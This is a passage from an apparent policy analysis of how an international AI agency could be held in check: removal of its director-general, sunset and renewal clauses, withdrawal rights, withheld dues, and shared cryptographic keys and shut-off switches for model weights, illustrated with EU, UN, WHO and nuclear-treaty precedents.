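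Members of the European Parliament have recently used censure more often, but with less effect. A tenth of them, currently 72, can propose a motion. It passes only with two-thirds of the votes cast and an absolute majority of all members, which means 361 of 720 (Politis, *European Parliament Rejects Vote of No Confidence in the European Commission*). Parliament rejected one motion in July 2025 (European Parliament, *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission*), two that October (European Parliament, *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*) and another in January 2026 (Bonini, 2026, *European Parliament saves von der Leyen for the fourth time*).

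| Motion against the Commission | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | 232 | 293 | 27 |
| July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 |
| October 2025, from the right | 179 | 378 | 37 |
| October 2025, from the left | 133 | 383 | 78 |
| January 2026 | 165 | 390 | 10 |

The July 2025 motion combined an allegation about the Commission president's conduct, over her text messages with the head of Pfizer, with claims of misused funds and interference in German and Romanian elections (AP News, *EU chief Ursula von der Leyen comfortably survives a confidence vote*, 2025). The later motions were mostly about policy. Both October motions criticized a trade deal with the United States, according to Commersant. The January motion concerned a trade agreement with South American countries, which EU governments had approved. Its sponsors also accused the Commission of exceeding its powers, but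 the Parliament had voted the day before to refer the agreement to the EU's highest court (Euronews, 2026). The court is a better place to settle that question.

None of the four recent motions won even half the votes it needed, so the high threshold protected the Commission from removal over policy disputes. But DW's *EU's von der Leyen sails through no-confidence vote* (2025) reports that some of the president's centrist supporters used the July vote to secure policy promises. Such bargaining is normal in a parliament but would be improper in an inspectorate. A government that offered to support the director-general against a motion in exchange for fewer inspections could weaken the agency even if the motion failed.

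### Terms, grounds and procedure for removal

Both AI drafts give the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, as the chemical weapons treaty does. The council can recall her without stating any grounds, holding a hearing or commissioning an inquiry. The ISIA draft requires a two-thirds majority but doesn't specify whether abstentions count. If the council's 15 members split roughly as the conference that dismissed Bustani did, seven would vote for recall, one would vote against, and seven would abstain. She would lose her post if only yes and no votes counted, but keep it if recall needed the votes of ten members.

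A recall under the Coalition draft needs both powers' consent, so neither could repeat the campaign against Bustani on its own. But together they could dismiss a director-general who had found violations by both. Either could also refuse her a second term, which gives her a reason to avoid offending them near the end of her first.

A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure. It wouldn't have saved Bustani, whom the conference dismissed less than a year into his second term. It would also keep a bad director-general in office for longer, so it needs a removal procedure that works.

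The grounds for removal should include grave misconduct, serious neglect of duty and inability to do the job. A rule limited to personal misconduct would probably have protected most of the European commissioners of 1999, whose main fault was failing to supervise their staff. Neither disagreement with the agency's findings nor an unexplained loss of confidence should ever be a ground.

Independent investigators should examine the charges before any vote, and the director-general should see the evidence and have time to answer it. The council could then remove her by a recorded vote of two-thirds of all its members, with published reasons. A tribunal should be able to review the decision within perhaps 60 days, before a permanent successor takes office, so that a director-general who wins can return to work. Under the Coalition draft, removal would have to require that the investigators find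 a valid ground, because a voting threshold can't restrain two governments that agree.

If there were good evidence that the director-general was passing model weights to a foreign government, it would be reckless to leave her in charge during a two-month inquiry. The investigators could ask the council to suspend her on full pay for 30 days, with a deputy named in advance taking over. The council should be able to suspend her only at the investigators' request, because otherwise a majority could do so to block an inspection it disliked.

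## Sunset and renewal clauses

Drafters can include a sunset clause, which ends one of an agency's powers, or a whole treaty, on a set date unless members renew it. A director-general's job works the same way, ending with her term unless the council reappoints her.

The date in a sunset or renewal clause matters less than what happens by default if members can't agree. As with emergency measures, the side that wants a different outcome has to find the votes, so the result also depends on how many votes are required.

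| Default | Vote needed to change it | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power lapses | Easy, such as a majority | The majority, though it has to defend the power at each renewal | Emergency changes under the ISIA draft, after 30 days |
| The power lapses | Hard, such as unanimity | Any member that dislikes the power or wants something for its vote | EU sanctions on Russia |
| The power continues | Easy | The majority, and officials who would rather not have the debate | The EU's freeze on Russian state assets since December 2025 |
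| The power continues | Hard | Any member that wants to keep the power | UN sanctions on Iraq from 1990 |

Lawyers call the last arrangement a reverse veto because one member can stop a measure from ending, whereas an ordinary veto stops it from starting.

A voting threshold that seems tolerable for a single decision can be far too high for a power that must be renewed repeatedly. Suppose each member of a 15-member council independently votes to renew a useful power with probability 0.8. If the power comes up every three years, it would survive all five votes in 15 years 98% of the time under majority rule, 73% if renewal took ten votes, and only 11% if it took twelve. These figures exaggerate the danger, because members who voted yes once will usually do so again.

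### End dates in ordinary treaties

Time limits are normal in international law. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements registered with the UN. Over 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Escape clauses, which let a state suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty, are less common. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause.

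Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* classes limited duration as a collective device, while states use escape and withdrawal clauses individually, and these typically reduce the risk only for the state that uses them. A small country that wouldn't dare to defy an AI agency alone might therefore benefit more from an end date than from a right to leave.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use end dates more when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less when end dates are burdensome. In the coffee trade, for example, Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas in 1962 that would preserve their dominance, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that this dispute would have been intractable without an end date. Because each agreement expired,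 governments could renegotiate the quotas, which kept them cooperating for decades. They revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

End dates may also make a treaty easier to conclude. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Part of that difference could be due to subject matter, if governments both bargain longer over the most serious issues and want permanent rules for them.

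By this logic an AI treaty is a good candidate for an end date, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model will need in ten years. But letting it lapse might be catastrophic, whereas the end of the coffee agreement could only upset prices. The treaty data also provide little evidence about restraining an agency, because the average agreement in the sample doesn't create an international body.

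### UN sanctions on Iraq and Iran

The UN Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. In 1991 it scheduled regular reviews and made relief depend mainly on Iraq's disarmament. MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000) explains that the review process made the sanctions easier to keep than to lift, because the embargo continued if the Council couldn't agree. Russia, France and China began to dissent by early 1994, but the United States could veto any resolution to lift the embargo. American officials said more than once that it should last as long as Saddam Hussein held power, a condition the Council had not set.

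The sanctions on Iraq ended in 2003, according to Uppsala University's *Terminated sanctions*, after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein. Gordon (2024) describes lasting malnutrition, deaths from inadequate medical care and the disappearance of Iraq's middle class, and blames much of the damage on obscure procedures, including the reverse veto. The embargo made rebuilding weapons programmes harder, but it also gave Iraq less reason to cooperate with inspectors, since even full compliance might not have brought relief.

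The Council learned from this and set a one-year limit on the arms embargo it imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, which it let lapse in 2001.

In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Western governments were willing to lift the UN's sanctions but feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231 solved this with a "snapback". Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls the device a trigger termination and divides it into three parts: who may activate it, on what standard, and how long it takes. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under the resolution's sunset clause, if nobody used the snapback within ten years,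 the whole resolution would expire and the old sanctions would remain terminated.

The first attempt to use the snapback failed because of a dispute over who could activate it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the UN did not reimpose the sanctions.

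France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried again on August 28, 2025, about seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No agreement followed. On September 19 only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on September 28 without anyone needing to cast a veto. Security Council Report (2026) counts four vetoes in 2025, all on Gaza or Ukraine.

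Iran, Russia and China consider the restoration of UN sanctions void. They argue that the three European governments had themselves broken the deal by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that Iran had exceeded the deal's uranium limits for years and that they had started the procedure in January 2020. Russia and China hold that the UN's restrictions ended when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, while the Europeans and the United States hold that the old sanctions bind every state.

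Galbraith thought in 2015 that letting a single state act on its own belief gave barely enough protection against arbitrary use, and recommended higher thresholds for most future triggers. The dispute supports that advice. An AI treaty with a similar mechanism should also name a court or other body to decide quickly whether each activation is valid. Otherwise, each side can follow its own version of the law.

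The sunset probably affected the timing too. The three governments had to use the snapback by October or lose it, even though diplomacy might have benefited from more time after Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June. An AI agency's officials could also be tempted to use a power because it is about to lapse. Drafters could reduce this temptation by making orders issued under a power expire with it, so that officials gain nothing by issuing one at the last minute.

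### Unanimous renewal in the European Union

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, which date from 2014, lapse every six months unless all member governments renew them. This keeps a government from being bound to a policy it has come to oppose. It also lets each government demand concessions twice a year in exchange for its consent.

In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal of EU sanctions on Russia until the European Commission gave assurances about energy supplies. Sanctions on individuals are renewed separately, and that March the EU dropped several people from the list, including a businessman and Russia's sports minister, after Hungary demanded removals. If governments removed those names to win Hungary's vote rather than because the evidence had changed, the renewal rule led to the selective treatment that a check should prevent.

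Yet by mid-2025 governments had renewed the economic sanctions about 20 times. If each of the 27 governments had independently had a 1% chance of refusing each renewal, the sanctions would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving 20 renewals. Governments evidently used the threat of a lapse to bargain, and settled before the deadline.

In late 2025, EU leaders were considering a loan to Ukraine backed by about €210 billion in frozen Russian state assets. One member state's refusal to renew the freeze could have released the money to Russia and left the lenders without their security. On December 12 the Council of ministers moved the freeze to Article 122, the EU's economic emergency clause, which requires only the usual double majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The freeze no longer needs renewing and stays in place unless the Council decides otherwise. A week later the leaders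 chose to fund the loan by joint borrowing instead, but the freeze remained.

Most governments had a strong reason to act, because one or two members could have undone a policy the rest considered vital. Hungary's complaint is also reasonable, since EU foreign policy normally requires unanimity and the new legal basis removed its veto. If a renewal rule lets one member end an important measure, the others will look for a power that has no renewal rule. A sunset clause in an AI treaty would therefore need to cover every power that could produce the same effect.

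### Treaties that expired or became permanent

The treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, the first of the organisations that became the EU, had a 50-year term and expired on schedule in July 2002. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, because the EU's general rules then applied to coal and steel, and the community's remaining money went into a research fund.

In December 2002 the European Commission fined a group of Italian companies for fixing the price of steel bars, but it based the fines on the European Coal and Steel Community Treaty, which had expired five months earlier. The EU's General Court annulled the fines in 2007 for that reason, and the Commission had to start again on a different legal basis. An AI treaty with an end date should specify who finishes open investigations and who takes custody of the agency's secrets, including any model weights it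 holds.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the parties chose an indefinite extension in 1995. To get this extension, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals, and sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

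Countries without nuclear weapons had leverage in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension, but they could use it only once because the treaty was made permanent. The Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction that they were promised support for still doesn't exist, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. A series of fixed extensions would have preserved some of that leverage. It would also have made governments wonder every few years whether their neighbours would soon be free to build a bomb, which is a fair reason to prefer permanence.

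### Unlimited duration and an interim charter

Like the extended nuclear treaty, the ISIA draft has unlimited duration and regular review conferences, in its case every three years. But as with the reviews on Iraq, the agency's powers continue whatever the conference concludes. All member states must accept an amendment, so any one of them has a reverse veto and can block the removal of a power in the treaty's main text.

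Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style project to build AGI starts with an interim treaty. Members would replace it with "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. One of the plan's stated aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

The model is the interim agreement under which eleven countries launched the satellite organisation Intelsat in August 1964, which left the United States dominant. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* records that Article IX of the agreement required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969. The negotiators hoped to have these in force a year later, but members did not reach agreement until 1971. SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* gives the date it took effect as February 12, 1973, three years late. The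 delay did no great harm, because the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready.

The new terms were much less favourable to the United States. They capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40% and added an assembly in which each state had one vote. The United States accepted this partly because a global telephone network needs other countries to take part, and by 1973 more than 80 had joined.

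That bargaining position might not carry over to AGI. A country whose project could already do nearly all human work more cheaply than people might need its partners less after five years. The other members could then have little left to offer by Forethought's deadline. They would do better with a deadline tied to an earlier event, such as the first training run above an agreed size, when the United States would still need their chips and machinery.

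Forethought's treaty also doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continue, the United States can keep its 52% of the votes by letting the deadline pass. If they lapse, the limits on other countries' training might lapse too. An expert committee would settle disagreements over whether AGI has arrived, but the treaty doesn't specify who appoints the committee, and whoever does could influence when the five years begin.

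### Separating powers from prohibitions

Supporters of a halt have good reason to fear expiry dates. If the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP ended in, say, 2036, companies could stockpile chips beforehand and start training the day it expired. A government that expected its own companies to win the race could make the ban lapse just by refusing to renew it. Other states might start secretly before the deadline to avoid falling behind.

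This objection applies to the prohibition but not necessarily to the agency's powers. Galbraith notes that a sunset can cover one part of a Security Council resolution, and a treaty's sunset could be limited in the same way. For example, the ban could last indefinitely while the agency's authority to monitor researchers came up for renewal every three years.

Separating permanent rules from renewable powers can leave the rules without monitoring. UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed yearly renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which 13 of the Security Council's 15 members supported, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained legally binding, but the UN no longer had an expert body to report violations. Eleven governments later set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate. If an AI agency's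 inspections could lapse this easily, countries would soon have to trust each other to obey its permanent ban.

Drafters could therefore choose a different default for each provision. The periods and votes below are guesses for a council like the one in the ISIA draft.

| Provision | Default | Vote to change the default |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the largest training runs | Continues | Two-thirds of all council members |
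| Inspection of declared data centres and suspected sites | Continues | Two-thirds of all council members |
| Monitoring of individual researchers | Lapses after three years | A majority of all council members |
| Power to pause a whole class of training runs | Lapses after three years | A majority of all council members |
| Exemption for a project above the limits | Lapses after one year | Two-thirds of all council members |

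The first two rows leave some risk of abuse because a gap in either power could be irreversible. The next two cover broad powers that the agency could lose for a few months and still monitor the large chip clusters. Exemptions should lapse because they are the most likely form of favouritism, and the company that benefits has a strong incentive to prepare its case for renewal. Renewal by simple majority may become routine, but the agency would at least have to report how it had used the power. If a vote failed, a single 90-day extension would give members time to agree on a narrower version.

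None of this is easy to apply to the Coalition draft. Its council has two members, so a majority requires both countries, and either could get the default outcome by withholding its vote. The drafters could let the powers that the two countries use to verify each other's compliance continue indefinitely, but have those used on other members lapse unless a majority of those members voted to renew them.

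## Withdrawal rights and the withholding of funds

A withdrawal clause lets a single state end an agency's power over it and withdraw its funding, whereas a sunset clause ends the agency's power over every member at once.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and complaints count for more if the organisation fears losing the person who makes them. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses.

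In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer applied this idea to states and counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so withdrawal is uncommon but not extraordinary. Unlike a breach, withdrawal is public and lawful, and the remaining members normally can't use the treaty to punish it. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984. It rejoined both after they had changed in ways it wanted.

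Threats to leave work much better for powerful members, because their departure affects the other members more. When a small state leaves, the main effect is that it loses its own vote. Helfer thinks weaker states have a better chance of succeeding if they act together.

A state also has more reason to leave a treaty if it keeps the benefits afterward. Members of a trade agreement can deny lower tariffs to a country that quits, but countries that repair the ozone layer cannot exclude anyone from the benefit. The benefits of an AI ban are mostly like those of ozone repair. If everyone else refrains from building superintelligence, a state that has left is safer too, and it is free to train larger models in the meantime. Drafters therefore have a good reason to attach serious consequences to withdrawal.

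The cost of leaving also determines how much abuse a member will put up with. Suppose unfair treatment costs a country $2 billion a year and leaving would cost $50 billion a year. The country would stay and complain, and the agency could treat it far worse before a threat to leave became believable.

Governments already face consequences for leaving international organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) studied 488 exits since 1914 and found that they were typically strategic and damaging to the departing state, and often temporary. Their book *Exit from International Organizations* finds that investors see more political risk in a state that has left, but that its material losses are small on average. Schmidt found that when a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the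 next seven years.

International organisations usually survive a member's withdrawal. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that many can absorb the loss of an average member, and that reform is more likely than collapse. But the United States would not be an average member of an AI agency, and the agency would probably collapse if it left. Reform would also not necessarily restrain the agency. *Between Crisis and Revival*, which covers regional organisations, finds that the changes that follow threats to leave often make the organisation stronger.

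### Notice periods and what they allow

| Agreement | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | Main consequence of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes, to the other parties and the Security Council | It keeps the nuclear plants it built as a member |
| WTO agreement | 6 months | No | It loses its trading rights under the agreement |
| EU treaty, Article 50 | Up to 2 years, unless all agree to extend | No | The two sides negotiate the terms |
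| WHO, for the United States | 1 year | No | It owes its unpaid dues |
| Both AI drafts | 12 months | No | It gives up large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council, which discussed it that April and took no action. The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the chair of their next meeting kept North Korea's nameplate instead of ruling on the question. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

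The treaty's members had almost four years between the withdrawal and the bomb, and still didn't stop it. An AI agency might have less than a day to act, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 39,000 H100 chips could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit about seven hours after a withdrawal took effect.

No member has ever left the WTO, although any member can do so with six months' notice. The US House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Helfer cites the view that threats to leave the WTO have little credibility because a member would lose so much by leaving. The United States had less to lose by staying and blocking the appointment of judges, which it did while keeping all its trading rights.

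### Britain's departure from the EU

Before the 2016 referendum, the threat of exit won Britain some concessions. EU leaders agreed to let it restrict benefits for newly arrived EU workers and to exempt it from the goal of "ever closer union". The offer lapsed when the British voted to leave.

Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left the European Union in January 2020, after three extensions. Under Article 50, the departing state takes no part in the other governments' discussions of its departure, and the deadline puts most of the pressure on that state. Britain agreed to pay for commitments it had made as a member, which will cost it roughly £30 billion. Its official forecaster assumes that leaving will lower productivity by 4% in the long run.

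There is little sign that Britain's departure itself restrained the EU. The remaining governments stayed united in the talks, and parties in other member states that had wanted to leave mostly dropped the idea. In 2020 the EU began borrowing jointly on a large scale, which a British government would probably have resisted. The departure had removed one of the members most likely to object, as with Hirschman's railway customers.

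### The United States and the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO on January 20, 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Polskie Radio reports that he cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, and that his administration considered American payments unfairly high compared with China's. The United States provided over $1.2 billion in 2022–2023, about 18% of the WHO's budget, while China gave just over $156 million.

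American law requires a year's notice and payment of what the country owes before the United States can leave the WHO. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million, while *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) gives a figure of over $130 million. The United States refuses to pay, and the WHO regards the withdrawal as incomplete until it does. The debt may matter if a later government wants to return. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the WHO around 1950, but they came back within a few years and paid part of their arrears.

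The one-year notice period did little to protect the WHO, because US funding stopped well before US membership ended. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, the WHO eliminated almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, between January and June 2025. 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that the WHO cut its 2026–2027 budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Other governments had also reduced their contributions.

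These cuts made the WHO smaller but don't address the American complaints, one of which was that member states had too much political influence over it. Yet The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China is now the largest payer of compulsory dues, though its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025. The other members also agreed to raise these dues by 20%, which makes the WHO a little less dependent on any one donor. The United States no longer takes part in negotiations there, so it has less chance of getting the reforms it wanted. Rigby and Farge (2026), in *US withdraws from the World Health Organisation*, quote an American official who ruled out a return.

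### Withholding dues

A member can also put pressure on an organisation by withholding funds while keeping its seat. The United States has done this repeatedly, with mixed results.

Withdrawing participation and funds worked at the IAEA in 1982, after the conference of all members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out and suspended its payments, which made up about a quarter of the agency's budget. It returned the next year, once the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

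Withholding funds also worked at the UN. In 1994 Congress held back part of the American dues to press for an independent inspector general, and the UN created an internal oversight office that July. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million of a larger debt in return for reforms, and the UN then lowered the American share of its regular budget from 25% to 22%. The 1994 episode is the best argument for withholding because it gave the UN a check that serves every member, whereas the 1999 deal mainly saved the United States money.

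Withholding funds failed at UNESCO. In 2011, after the other members admitted Palestine, the United States stopped paying its dues, which were 22% of the budget. It lost its vote two years later. UNESCO cut its spending but kept Palestine as a member. The United States left, rejoined in 2023 owing about $619 million, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

Under the ISIA draft, members would pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's. On the current UN scale, the United States pays 22%, China 20% and South Korea about 2%. The agency might have to send inspectors home if the United States stopped paying, but could cover the loss of South Korea's dues by delaying some purchases. The draft has no penalty for failing to pay, whereas the UN and the IAEA take away the vote of a member that falls about two years behind. Under the Coalition draft, states outside the council would have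 no dues to withhold.

Members can also abuse the ability to withhold funds. For example, a government hiding a data centre could withhold money for inspections and claim to be protesting. A member with a grievance could instead pay its disputed dues into an account held by a third party until an independent reviewer ruled on the complaint. This would still put pressure on the agency, but a reserve fund could keep its inspections going for some months. The council could also use its power to cap dues so that no member pays more than, say, 15% of the total.

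### Withdrawal under the AI drafts

Both AI drafts let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have endangered its supreme interests. The wording comes from arms control treaties, but the drafts leave out the nuclear treaty's requirement that a departing state explain those events on the record.

During the 12-month notice period, the withdrawing state must help the agency ensure that the state can't develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and its "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment", or disable them permanently. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, which includes ordinary phone processors and most modern memory. For South Korea, leaving could therefore mean shutting down much of the industry that supplied about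 a fifth of its exports in 2024.

A state that withdrew couldn't easily rebuild, because both drafts presume that members will refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. It could also still face protective actions, including military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

Hirschman's theory depends on members being able to threaten to leave, but the If Anyone Builds It draft could discourage them from even hinting at it. Under the draft, the agency decides whether to let a member buy AI chipmaking equipment based partly on the risk that the member will withdraw. A government that threatened to leave over an unfair inspection might have its next order refused.

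Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. They worry that one country might leave to race for superintelligence and that others would follow, and they point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme. This danger is real and explains why they chose barriers to withdrawal that no trade or health organisation has.

In an online discussion of the Coalition draft, a critic called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would give an agency power it could never take back. One of the draft's authors replied that he lacked expertise and had little confidence in the specific terms. He expected leaders to sign only if they were already worried about superintelligence. He thought leaving would then look unattractive, because members could keep using AI chips while outsiders would be denied them or risk having their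 AI projects disrupted.

This is a fair explanation of why the agreement might last. It doesn't answer the critic's worry about taking power back, because if members would lose too much by leaving, the agency has little reason to fear that they will.

For most states with an AI or chip industry, then, the right to withdraw under these drafts exists almost entirely on paper. A country with no large clusters or chip plants could leave easily, but its departure would barely affect the agency. The United States and China are exceptions, because nobody could force either to disable its data centres, and other states would hardly bomb a nuclear power to enforce the clause. Under the Coalition draft, a departing superpower would also keep its council seat during the year of notice, and since the council must approve who takes control of the chips, it could veto every candidate. The threat to leave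 would therefore restrain the agency mostly for the benefit of these two countries, which need protection from it least.

### Between free exit and no exit

If members can leave easily, a ban lasts only until a capable state wants to break it. But making withdrawal ruinous deprives members of a defence against an abusive agency, and no notice period solves both problems.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a withdrawal period of four months, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to leave and stay ahead if an outsider started to catch up. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. That makes sense for a clause aimed at outside competitors, but it would leave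 members with no lawful way to withdraw if the agency itself abused its power. Members might leave anyway, since Helfer finds that states under enough pressure leave even when a treaty has no exit clause, as Indonesia left the UN in 1965.

A state could instead suspend a single obligation. The treaty would have to allow this explicitly, because under general treaty law a state normally has to leave the whole treaty. Russia tried something similar in 2023 without such a clause, when it suspended New START but promised to respect the limits on warheads. The United States rejected the suspension as invalid, but could no longer inspect Russian bases to check whether Russia kept its promise.

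A state's right to suspend its duties should therefore cover only those that other states can do without for a while. If an inspector leaked a South Korean company's model, for example, South Korea could stop giving the agency copies of models for 90 days, but inspectors would still count chips and read power meters. South Korea would also have to halt every training run above 10^22 FLOP during that time, so that no government could use a suspension to hide such a run.

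Serious abuse might justify leaving the agency but not the ban. If an independent panel found serious abuse and the agency failed to correct it within, say, 90 days, a state could leave and have its chips and factories checked by inspectors from a group of countries that both sides accepted. As a partial precedent, Brazil and Argentina have checked each other's nuclear material through a joint agency, alongside the IAEA, since the early 1990s. The panel would need members whom the council could not appoint or dismiss. The substitute inspectors would have to be as strict as the originals, or states would invent grievances to get easier inspections.

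Under the Coalition draft, the United States and China might accept a collective right for the other members more readily than a panel that could judge the council. If a quarter of those members gave notice of withdrawal within the same six months, the agency would have to call a conference of all members within 30 days, publish the complaints and answer each one. The ban and the inspections would continue during this process, and any state could cancel its notice once it was satisfied. This would give smaller countries some of the bargaining power that a superpower has when it threatens to leave on its own.

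## Technical locks that need several states' consent

A technical lock makes certain actions impossible without the consent of several governments, even if the agency's officials have decided to go ahead. For example, a director-general could not pass a model's weights to a friendly government if she held only part of the key that decrypts them. By contrast, a government that threatens to leave the agency is trying to influence the people who run it.

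Nuclear weapons have had similar locks, called permissive action links, for decades. These keep a weapon locked until several authorised people take part in unlocking it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite them in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and suggest that several parties could share a "start switch" for very large training runs, but they call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. Permissive action links protect a country from its own officials, so they are weak evidence that rival governments could share a lock. Earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagined two rival institutes giving each other some control over how each uses a new AI technology.

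### Splitting a key

The basic tool is threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One holder alone can't work out the secret, because a line through her point could cross the axis at any height. Requiring three holders takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring *k* holders takes a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use very large whole numbers and a form of remainder arithmetic, which removes the hints that an ordinary graph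 might give.

The same *k*-of-*n* rule can apply to signatures. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a system that accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised people have signed them. Signatures suit recurring decisions because each new order needs a fresh set. A shared key offers less protection after its first use, since anyone who keeps the recovered key or the decrypted weights can use them again without further consent.

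One remedy is to decrypt a model's weights only inside secure chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) describes chips that encrypt a model during training. Nobody can then run it outside an approved environment until an oversight body, or several parties jointly, releases a key. This delays the model's release but doesn't stop the developer from misusing it internally.

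### The key and the switch in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style project would encrypt the project's model weights and split the key among the nine founding members. Unlocking the weights would require two-thirds of the founders, or six, so any four could block it.

The United States holds 52% of the votes but counts here as one founder of nine, so it has no more power over the weights than New Zealand. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 don't include the United States, so the others could unlock the weights over its objection. If founders decided independently, a well-justified request that each approved with probability 0.8 would unlock the weights 91% of the time, and a doubtful one that each approved with probability 0.5 would unlock them 25% of the time.

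Forethought wants this lock to guard against the United States seizing the project's data centres once it has created AGI. But half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and a model's weights normally have to be decrypted before it can run, so the key protects stored copies much better than a model already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a way to deal with this by dividing the model itself. One party would run most of its layers and another would run a small but essential part, so neither could use the model without the other's continuing help.

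Forethought proposes putting shut-off switches in the data centres and giving the leaders of every founding member access to them. If each founder can use the switches alone, any one of them can halt the project and the other eight can't prevent it, which is the opposite of how the key works. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of halting the project for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of at least one such halt that year would be 37%. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix mentions neither the key nor the switches.

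A bill in the US Congress would give a single government a comparable power. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

### Permissions that expire

A government that has seized a data centre can also cut the cable that would carry a stop signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

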